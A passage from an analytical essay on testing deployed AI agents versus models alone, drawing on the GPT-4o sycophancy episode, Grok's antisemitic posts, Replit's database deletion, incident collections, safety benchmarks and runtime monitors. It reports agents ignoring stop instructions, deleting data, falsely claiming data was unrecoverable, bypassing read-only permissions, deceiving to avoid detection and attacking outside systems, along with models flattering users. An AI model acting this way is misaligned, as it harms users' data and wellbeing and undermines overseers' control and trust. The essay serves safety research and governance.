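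It also makes little sense to ask what percentage of an incident the model caused. Suppose agents attack outside systems in 10% of runs when a badly trained model works in permissive surroundings, and in 0.1% of runs if either the training or the surroundings are better. Improving either one alone would then prevent 99% of the attacks, so the two shares would add up to 198%. The published experiments suggest a similar pattern, because changing either the weights or the surroundings had large effects, but no one has yet varied both in a single study of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

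Each organisation's response depended largely on what it could change. AISI doesn't train the models it tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised the design of its tests, and that it could resume most evaluations at the end of September. OpenAI removed the software store from its research sandboxes and also stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. The online shop, like AISI, has to leave the weights to the developer. If its agent goes out of bounds, the shop can restrict permissions, write clearer instructions, watch the agent more closely or buy a different model.

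## What failures in products already in use show

The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 were doing hacking exercises, mostly with safeguards turned off. Products also fail in everyday use, and three failures from 2025 are publicly documented well enough to ask whether testing the model alone could have found the fault. ChatGPT flattered its users, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database.

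### ChatGPT's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the new version replied that the idea "has potential". It also fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update had gone through four kinds of check, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with employees.

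| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users, with some on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Hands-on sessions with staff who know how the model should behave | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| A trial with a small share of real users (an A/B test) | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |

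None of these checks specifically measured flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone noticed that the new version validated users too readily, and discussed the problem before the launch. The company launched it anyway because the trial had gone well, and has since called that the wrong decision.

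A test of the model alone could probably have found the fault, since a single reply about a cereal cafe shows it. OpenAI later built such a test, which gives a model a fixed set of messages that resemble real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, a drop of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. This is only one comparison, but the offline test came close to predicting the change in the live product.

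The loop mattered more as a cause of the fault. For this update, OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so flattery got thumbs-up ratings, which trained the next version to flatter more. The weights don't change during a conversation, but over a few months users' ratings change them, so the weights are part of a slower loop that includes the users. OpenAI thinks several other changes may have contributed, including one to how ChatGPT uses its memory of earlier conversations.

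Of the four checks, only the trial with real users ran the product in its actual environment, and its results favoured the faulty version. The trial measured whether people liked the replies and came back, which is close to what the new reward had encouraged. Running the real loop didn't help because nobody had defined flattery as a harmful outcome and counted it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

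Tests of the model also become less reliable in longer conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another model playing a user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Half went through ChatGPT's ordinary interface and half through the API, which developers use to send text to a model from their own software. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in the interface. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the interface. GPT-5 differed less, and in the opposite direction, so an API test would have made GPT-4o look worse than the product and GPT-5 look better.

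With only 14 conversations per combination of model and interface, the exact ratios are uncertain. The comparison also assumes that both interfaces used the same model. OpenAI's documentation supports this, but Kirgis and colleagues found that one API model's behaviour reversed completely within two months, so OpenAI may have been changing the model's weights while keeping its name.

The most serious harm took longer to develop than the period any of these tests covered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. OpenAI had also gone back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered too sycophantic. The company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs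 of distress, so it had no feedback about this harm.

The GPT-4o case is therefore mixed. The fault was in the model's weights and showed up in single replies, but a feedback loop produced it, and counting flattering replies would not have measured how weeks of them affect someone who is unwell.

### Grok's posts

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people on the social network X when they tag it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the code around the model. The update had gone live the night before and stayed live for 16 hours. The company said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

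According to xAI's longer explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update accidentally brought back some old instructions. These included instructions not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI experimented with the instructions, including by removing parts of them, and concluded that these lines were responsible. The explanation describes how staff traced the fault after the posts appeared, but doesn't mention any test that the update had passed beforehand.

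In a thread full of hateful posts, Grok has to be hateful to follow an instruction to match the tone. Its reply then becomes part of the thread, and the next person who tags Grok adds a post that may be more extreme. xAI says the instructions made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already brought out in the same thread.

In a slower loop, Grok's earlier output came back to it through the web as information about itself. Willison (2025) quotes xAI on a later problem with Grok 4. The model has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme from its earlier output. Deleting the old instructions couldn't fix this, because the meme was already on other people's pages. xAI changed Grok's prompts again.

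The experiments are good evidence that the instructions triggered the posts, because they varied the chatbot's surroundings and kept the chatbot the same. But they don't show that the model was irrelevant. xAI said that the instructions led Grok "to ignore its core values in certain circumstances", which means a few lines about tone were enough to override those values. A different model might have refused, and xAI hasn't reported trying one. The company also had an interest in blaming old code rather than its main product. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) concludes that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it draws on probably all played a part.

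Besides the accidental change, xAI had made a deliberate one over the preceding holiday weekend, when it added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. A programmer quoted by Fortune (2025) pointed out that changing a system prompt can alter an AI's behaviour quickly without a full update. A company that tests only when it has a new model will miss changes like these.

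A tester who gave the bare model a list of questions would probably not have found the fault. One who gave it the old instructions and a hateful thread might have found it in a single reply, without running a loop. But that tester would have needed to know that the deployed system would put those instructions in the model's input, and the people who wrote the update evidently didn't know. The test would have had to run on the complete system after every code change. Grok's failure is therefore strong evidence against relying on tests of the model alone. It is weaker evidence about feedback, because xAI hasn't reported how many of the posts came from threads that Grok's own replies had made worse.

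### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using Replit's agent to build an app. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's database, which held 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr's account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters while it was supposed to leave the code alone. It ran queries, got empty results, and then issued the destructive commands. It then claimed that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin played down the loss because the data were real but the app was a demo.

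Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running an app. Lemkin's team didn't know this and assumed that mistakes made during development couldn't reach the live data. In Leveson's terms, the people in charge had a wrong process model. The same delete command would have done little harm in a separate test database, so a tester who saw only the command couldn't have judged how dangerous it was.

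A model test could still have found part of the problem. Testers can measure how often a model keeps making changes after someone tells it to stop, or claims without checking that a backup doesn't exist. The false claim also had a cause outside the model, since the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, but a model can express uncertainty when it lacks information. Neither Lemkin's account nor the posts by Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, describe what tests the agent had passed.

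Masad wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post reproduced by NDTV (2025). Whether a deletion is possible is a property of the closed loop. Replit responded mainly by separating the development database from the production database, which holds the live data. According to its current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. This protects the data from direct commands however often the model ignores instructions.

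The documentation also describes some remaining routes to a loss:

- When a user publishes an app, changes that the agent made to the structure of the development database also apply to the live one. Replit warns about changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. If someone has renamed a table and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the live data in it are lost.
- An app may use a database from another company, which Replit's separation doesn't cover.
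- On Replit's older infrastructure, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases only on 8 June 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's loss.

The first of these routes involves a person. The agent can propose a change that would delete live data, and the survival of the data then depends on whether the user understands the warning. In the online shop, too, an engineer's approval was useful only if the engineer knew how many intact copies remained.

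Replit also promised a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything, but Lemkin doubted that this would enforce a code freeze. So the company removed the most damaging consequence of the agent ignoring an instruction, but not the agent's tendency to ignore instructions.

Of the three failures, this one most clearly supports the case for the loop. The loss required both a disobedient agent and a shared database, and the separation could have prevented it without changing the weights. A more obedient model would have made the loss less likely, but it wouldn't have allowed Replit to promise that it would never happen again.

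### METR's list of agent incidents

These three cases became public because they were embarrassing or an angry customer had an audience. They show that such failures can happen but not how often, so researchers have begun to collect incidents more systematically.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR scores each incident on two scales, *overreach*, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and *deception*, which is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. An agent in the bottom tier stays within its task, one further up gets around routine security or monitoring, and one at the top resists people actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then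 ranks the incidents within each tier.

The scales therefore describe an agent's behaviour relative to the oversight around it. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

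That conclusion is correct for the listed incidents, but we can't infer much from them about unlisted ones. If an agent had erased its logs successfully, METR would have been less likely to hear about it. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

The sources also affect what the list contains. METR found 18 of the incidents in its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Two came anonymously from companies. The remaining 24 came from public documents, and METR believes that most of these happened during real use. Anthropic's reports on its models supplied 21 of the 24, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. Anthropic may just publish more, so counting incidents by company may not show whose agents behave worse. Such a count would also favor companies that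 disclose less.

### 698 incidents from posts on X

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) assembled a much larger collection for *Scheming in the wild*, a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer didn't intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction without hiding it.

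Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI along with scheming or a reaction such as shock, and that contained an image or a link to a chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

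Most of the 698 barely qualified, with 516 scoring exactly 5. That score means that scheming or something like it was more plausible than an ordinary mistake, but that the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the source not fully credible. None scored 9 and only one scored 8. In that one, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post shaming the volunteer who rejected it. This needed a loop, since the agent was responding to a rejection that its own earlier action had prompted.

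Two experts rated 52 posts to check Claude's scoring. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the experts scored 0.70 with each other and Claude scored 0.77 with their consensus, which suggests that Claude can apply the scale about as well as a person. But the 52 included posts chosen as examples of each behaviour, whereas only 895 of the 183,420 screened posts, fewer than 1 in 200, scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to just 0.2% of the screened posts, about 367 of those 895 (41%) would be errors. A sample of 52 is far too small to rule out an error rate that low, although the instructions told Claude to choose the lower score when in doubt.

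The reports are more useful as evidence that particular failures can happen outside laboratories. In one, an agent that wasn't allowed to delete files found another way to delete them. In another, an agent edited a settings file to change its permission from reading to writing. OpenAI's Codex, running in read-only mode, noted the restriction in its written reasoning and then wrote a file anyway. If these reports are accurate, agents in ordinary use sometimes get around their permissions.

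The worst losses in the collection look less like scheming. One agent deleted a company's entire live infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. Another erased a user's whole drive when asked to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that poor understanding could explain such cases as well as hidden goals could. The distinction matters a great deal for improving the model, but a closed-loop claim that the data will survive is false either way.

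### What the counts leave out

Neither collection can give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Even if people had reported every incident, 698 failures would mean one in about 1,400 runs if there were a million runs, and one in about 14 million if there were ten billion. Dividing 698 by the 183,420 posts doesn't help, since those posts are mostly complaints about AI and not a sample of its use.

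Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and general negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, so people talking more about AI doesn't fully explain the rise. But neither comparison measures how much people were using agents, and several popular ones came out in those months, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people could run themselves. The risk per run stayed about the same if the number of agent runs rose fivefold, and fell by about half if it rose tenfold. The increase in incidents was highly statistically significant, which rules out chance but doesn't identify the cause.

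The collection also depends on what people choose to post. Programmers and AI enthusiasts are common on X, people are more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones, and employees often can't share what happened at work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these limits and think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. People may also have become quicker to post about agents once those posts began attracting attention.

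Because of these gaps, the collections also can't show whether the model or the loop contributes more to the failures. A screenshot rarely shows the full instructions, the permissions or what the model would have done in another harness. If most reports name one model, that model may be the least safe, the most popular or the one people most often trust with their files.

A company that holds the records of every conversation can sample ordinary ones too, so it can estimate how common a problem is, which no collection of posts can show. After it released GPT-5, OpenAI examined a statistical sample of this kind and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show how many of those people ChatGPT had made worse, since some would have been ill anyway. To find that out, OpenAI would have to compare them with similar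 people who had used a different version or none.

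## Whether a deployed loop can be specified and tested

OpenAI could estimate how many users showed signs of psychosis because ChatGPT was already in use. A company that wants such an estimate before release has to test the loop, and the main objection to loop-level assurance is that nobody can do this properly. The shop's environment includes customers, engineers and other companies' software, which can all change after the test. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues that designers can't list an agent's possible failures in advance, so testing alone can't provide the assurance that safety-critical uses require. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, call verification before deployment intractable.

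The objection also applies to tests of the model alone, since the deployed loop will produce inputs that the tester didn't choose. But a loop test can go wrong in more ways, because it also has to imitate how the environment responds.

### What a simulated environment leaves out

Customers are probably the hardest part of the shop to simulate, and testers usually have a language model play them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks how well this works on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles flight bookings and retail orders. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

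The simulated customers cooperated more than real people did and gave all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with real people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

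The shop can't fix this by subtracting a few points from its results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made an agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Both studies measured task success, not harm, but a shop whose test customers never get angry won't learn how its agent responds to an angry customer.

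Simulated software has similar problems. In ToolEmu, an early safety benchmark, GPT-4 generates the replies that the agent's tools would give. According to Li and colleagues, this cuts a test from about eight hours to 15 minutes, but people judged that only 68.8% of the failures it found were realistic. That check doesn't cover the failures ToolEmu missed.

### How far safety benchmarks agree

Li and colleagues' survey, from May 2026, covers 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour, plus five related datasets and tools. They classified the benchmarks in six ways:

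| What they classified | How the 40 benchmarks divide |
|---|---|
| Where the pressure to misbehave comes from | Material in the environment 13, other agents 9, incentives in the task 8, the agent's own tendencies 6, the user 4 |
| How realistic the environment is | Simplified sandbox 34, real tools in sealed containers 4, live systems 1, tools imitated by a language model 1 |
| What the agent can do | Fixed set of tools 26, open-ended tools 7, planning with lasting memory 6, text only 1 |
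| How runs are scored | Fixed rules 28, a language model 7, a mixture 4, human-written criteria 1 |
| What the score describes | Single actions 16, patterns of behaviour 11, outcomes 10, dispositions 3 |
| Whether usefulness counts | Safety only 24, both reported separately 12, one combined score 3, needless refusals measured 1 |

A typical benchmark therefore gives the agent a few fixed tools in a sandbox, while the shop's coding agent can run almost any command. None of the 40 systematically measures how safety changes over extended use, and none tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when its harness summarises a long history.

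Li and colleagues then ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks. AgentHarm has users ask for harmful things. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and ODCV-Bench puts agents under pressure to break rules in order to meet a target. Four of the models show how much the unsafe rates varied:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
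| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. W was 0.10, and chance alone would produce at least that much agreement about 94% of the time.

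There are reasons to be careful with this result. InjecAgent hardly ranks the models, since ten of the twelve scored zero. The AgentDojo scores are also odd. Three models resisted all 50 attacks in InjecAgent but failed against nearly all 250 in AgentDojo, although both benchmarks test hidden instructions. Li and colleagues explain this by saying that very capable models follow every instruction, including the hidden ones. A scoring error such as a reversed scale is still worth ruling out. The strongest correlation between any two benchmarks was −0.53, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, and reversing one scale would make it positive.

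If the scores are right, the disagreement may come more from the different risks tested than from the quality of the benchmarks, because refusing a criminal user and ignoring a hidden instruction are different skills. Within AgentDojo, the rankings in four simulated settings, including banking and travel, agreed closely, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, which suggests that a ranking can hold in a new environment if the danger stays the same. The shop should therefore test for the hazards in its own analysis, such as losing the second copy of its orders, instead of looking for the model that is safest in general.

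### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose each run of the shop's agent loses orders with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with n clean runs at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

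A claim that the agent loses orders in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000 test runs without a lost order. At 1,000 tasks a week, that would take the shop 30 weeks of live work. A simulator would be faster, but the result would apply to the simulator's loop rather than the shop's.

Failures make the test longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates controllers trained by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 132 if three fail. For the shop's claim, a single failure raises the requirement from 30,000 runs to about 47,000. If the shop repairs the fault, it has a different loop and has to start counting again. It also can't restart the count without a repair, because an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing each time, and a shop that keeps trying will eventually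 get its 30,000 clean runs.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

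Testers can use fewer runs if they concentrate on situations where failures are likely, then adjust the results for having chosen those situations too often. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for language models on maths problems, and finds that the method reduces the number of runs most when failures are concentrated in a few places. The shop could similarly test the agent on a full disk much more often than disks really fill up. But the shop would need to know how often disks fill up, and to have realised that full disks are dangerous.

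For dangerous tasks with many steps, testers often start the agent from prepared states partway through. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show how much the conclusions from such a test depend on the environment. Suppose a task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. A shared message board like the one OpenAI's agents built can preserve progress between runs, which moves the number of attempts the claim can cover closer to 10.

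Both numbers depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the deployed agent is no more likely to succeed at a step than it was in the test, whatever has happened so far. The test doesn't check this. For example, suppose 1% of servers contain a leaked password that lets the agent through two steps, and the agent fails both steps on all other servers. Tests on fresh servers would show a 1% success rate at each step, which suggests a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both in two attempts. The real chance is 1 in 100, because an agent that passes the first step has the password for the second.

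### What a change does to old evidence

Clean runs are evidence only about the loop that produced them, and small changes to that loop can matter a lot. Li and colleagues cite a study in which removing one tool lowered the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. OpenAI's comparison of harnesses shows how much the prompt and harness together can affect results. Some agents also change without a new release. Bengio and colleagues describe research from Shanghai AI Lab in which agents that learn from experience became less safe because of memories of particular incidents.

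If the shop updates its agent every four weeks, each version completes about 4,000 tasks. Even if all of them are clean, the shop can claim only that this version fails less often than about once in 1,300 runs. To claim more from live use, it has to argue that some evidence from earlier versions still applies.

Some safety evidence still holds after a deployed loop changes. If a shop has shown that its orders survive any command its agent's account can issue, that argument holds for a new model too, unless the model can get around the account's limits. It also holds if the shop removes a tool, because it already covered the remaining commands. A measured failure rate is less likely to hold after a change. An agent that loses its delete command might leave the files alone or look for another way to delete them, so the shop has to measure again.

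The shop can therefore record what each piece of evidence depends on. A test of the database's row-count check depends on the database software, not the model. A measurement of how often engineers approve bad deletions depends partly on how the agent words its requests, so a new model makes it out of date. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a certificate that ties one version of an agent to its test evidence, with a formal list of its permissions, subject areas and safety properties. This would make it obvious that an updated agent needs new evidence, but it wouldn't reveal that engineers had moved the website onto the test database, because that changes the environment but not the agent's version.

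### Predicting harm while the agent runs

The usual response to these difficulties is to keep gathering evidence while the agent works, and to intervene when a run starts to look dangerous. ProbGuard, the monitor by Wang and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. An expert chooses some yes-or-no questions that turn the environment's countless states into a short list. For the robot that leaves the stove on, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Three questions give at most eight states.
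2. ProbGuard counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. When the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps, or about 17%. The program adds one to the count for every possible move, so that it doesn't treat a move it has never seen as impossible.
3. From these probabilities, it calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state from each of the others.
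4. During a live run, it looks up the current state. If the chance of staying safe is below a threshold, it stops the agent or adds a warning to its input.

To see how the third step works, suppose the shop tracks how many intact copies of its orders exist during a job. In past runs that had two copies, one copy was lost 10% of the time, and otherwise the job ended. With one copy left, the agent lost that too 5% of the time, restored the second copy 70% of the time, and finished the job 25% of the time. If h(2) and h(1) are the chances of eventually losing every copy, starting with two or one, then

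h(2) = 0.10 × h(1)

h(1) = 0.05 + 0.70 × h(2)

Solving the equations gives about 0.5% for h(2) and 5.4% for h(1). With a threshold of 95%, the monitor would intervene as soon as the second copy disappeared, because the chance of staying safe would then fall to 94.6%, although no orders would have been lost yet.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini:

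| What the monitor did | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stopped the agent | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stopped the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stopped the agent | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stopped the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warned the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all the unsafe runs but also lost more than four-fifths of the completed tasks. Warnings prevented fewer unsafe runs but preserved far more of the completed tasks.

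They also tested ProbGuard on self-driving software, which doesn't use a language model. It predicted every traffic violation and every collision. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms and gave warnings 0.01 to 15.8 seconds ahead. At 50%, it raised false alarms in 75% of the safe scenarios. At 70%, it gave the longest warning, 38.7 seconds, but raised false alarms in every safe scenario. The useful range of thresholds was therefore narrow, and the shop would have to find its own range.

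ProbGuard assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state in its short list. If the shop's list leaves out whether the backup program is still running, the monitor will treat a night when the program has stopped like any other. ProbGuard also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, since it learns its probabilities before deployment and doesn't update them. Warnings can break this assumption, because an agent that receives them may behave differently from the unwarned agent in the recordings.

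Wang and colleagues learned each set of probabilities from only 30 runs. They calculate that guaranteeing an estimate within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving scenarios and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. Even that guarantee would cover only the error from having too few runs, not errors from badly chosen states or a changed environment.

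AutoSpec deals with change by revising a monitor's rules as people approve or reject the agent's actions. For example, a rule might block every destructive command, including harmless deletions of temporary files. After enough people mark those deletions as safe, the program adds an exception. Ma and colleagues tested this on 291 recorded runs of coding and household agents, and it removed up to 94% of false alarms while still catching most unsafe runs. But it can only combine properties that someone has already programmed, and each domain had only 16 to 24 of these. Without a property for "another backup exists", it can't learn the rule the shop needs most.

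It also learns from unsafe actions after people have recognised them, which may be too late if the first one destroys the orders. Learning from live use therefore makes sense only if the shop can survive such failures.

### Restricting the loop

Giving an agent fewer permissions can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the general point that if engineers can prove most of a program's inputs are safe, they only have to sample the rest. If the rest makes up a share w of all runs and fails at a rate r, the overall failure rate is w × r. With sampling alone, it takes about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs.

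Suppose 99% of the shop's tasks only need to read the database, and the harness gives the agent a read-only account for those. The agent can then lose orders only in the other 1%. To keep the overall rate below 1 in 10,000, it has to fail in fewer than 1 in 100 of these tasks. Showing this takes about 300 clean runs instead of 30,000. This depends on the harness sorting the tasks correctly and on the agent being unable to get around the read-only account. A formal proof is sometimes possible for small controllers with known equations, but for the shop it would mostly cover permissions.

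Making actions reversible also helps. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limiting what each tool can reach and staging an agent's changes before they take effect. The shop might hold every deletion for 30 days, so that orders are lost only if the agent makes a bad deletion and nobody notices in time. The shop can test separately whether the agent makes bad deletions and whether staff notice them. If 3,000 runs produce no bad deletions and staff notice all 300 that the shop plants, the combined chance of a loss is below about 1 in 100,000, with at least 90% confidence. To reach the same bound by testing for losses directly, the shop would need about 230,000 runs without a loss. The planted deletions must be as hard to notice as real ones, and a waiting period cannot take back private data that the agent has already emailed to a customer.

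A sensible early test, and perhaps a safer one, is to let the agent only propose changes and compare its proposals with what the engineers do. This doesn't test the closed loop, because the agent never has to deal with the results of its own actions.

A narrower job leaves fewer situations to simulate, and the shop can also limit how long the agent works alone. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes limits that tighten when conditions get worse, covering the agent's autonomy, its tools and the number of steps before its next checkpoint. The shop might normally allow 50 steps between checkpoints, but only 5 when the disk is nearly full.

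All these restrictions make the agent less useful. Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy and usefulness in exchange for stronger guarantees. The read-only agent can't change the layout of a table, and staged deletions take up disk space and staff time. If engineers find the restricted agent too slow, they may give it a full account to get a job done, and then the shop's evidence no longer applies. A test that measures only safety doesn't detect the loss of usefulness. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, 24 measure only safety, and an agent that refuses every task can get a perfect score on them.

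### Standards for the deployed agent

Some standards and proposals now cover the deployed agent as well as the model. Bengio and colleagues describe Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI as the most direct example. It calls for companies to keep checking that a deployed agent still does its job and "is not affected by model drift or other changes in the environment". Read literally, this requirement is too strict, since almost any useful agent is affected by changes in its environment. It would be more realistic to require companies to detect changes that matter and respond in time.

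China's standards committee TC260 is drafting a *Basic Specification for Agent Safety*. According to Bengio and colleagues, it covers an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, so its requirements extend to what the agent has accumulated in use. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework from the University of Miami, starts from a company's particular use of an agent. The company works out what it must test before deployment, what to control while the agent runs and what evidence to keep. It then writes down which actions the agent may take and when the agent must ask a person.

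None of these documents is a completed safety case for a particular agent. They specify what a company should show, but the methods for showing it are less developed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* lists three obstacles to a usable standard: estimating failure rates from runs that aren't independent, keeping part of a guarantee when conditions drift, and extending guarantees to several interacting agents. The shop already faces the first two, and it will face the third when a supplier's agent starts placing orders.

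## Who can inspect the loop and who must answer for it

When a supplier's agent places orders with the shop's agent, no single company can see the whole loop. The shop knows its own database and staff, the supplier knows its own harness, and each model's developer knows how it trained the model. If a law makes one of these companies responsible for the loop, that company may lack the information or the power to make the loop safe.

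### What each party can see

A developer can examine a model's weights, training data and rewards. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could search millions of its own runs for tasks that had rewarded similar behaviour, which no outsider could have done. If customers use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can also see the text they send, but that text doesn't show whether the shop's backup program is still running. A developer that publishes its model's weights may see nothing of how the model is used.

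The shop can count its backups, but it can't tell whether a change in training made the new model worse at noticing warnings. Many companies also buy a finished agent, which puts another company between them and the model's developer. Jason Lemkin, a Replit customer, didn't know that his app used one database for both testing and live data.

Outside testers depend on what the companies let them see. Even the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who read OpenAI's transcripts, didn't examine its training. An outside tester of the shop's agent would need the developer's cooperation for the model and the shop's for everything else.

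### Models and high-risk systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". The shop's agent is a system in this sense, and the network inside it is a model.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The European Commission's examples include loss of control and cyber offence, according to Fortune (2026).

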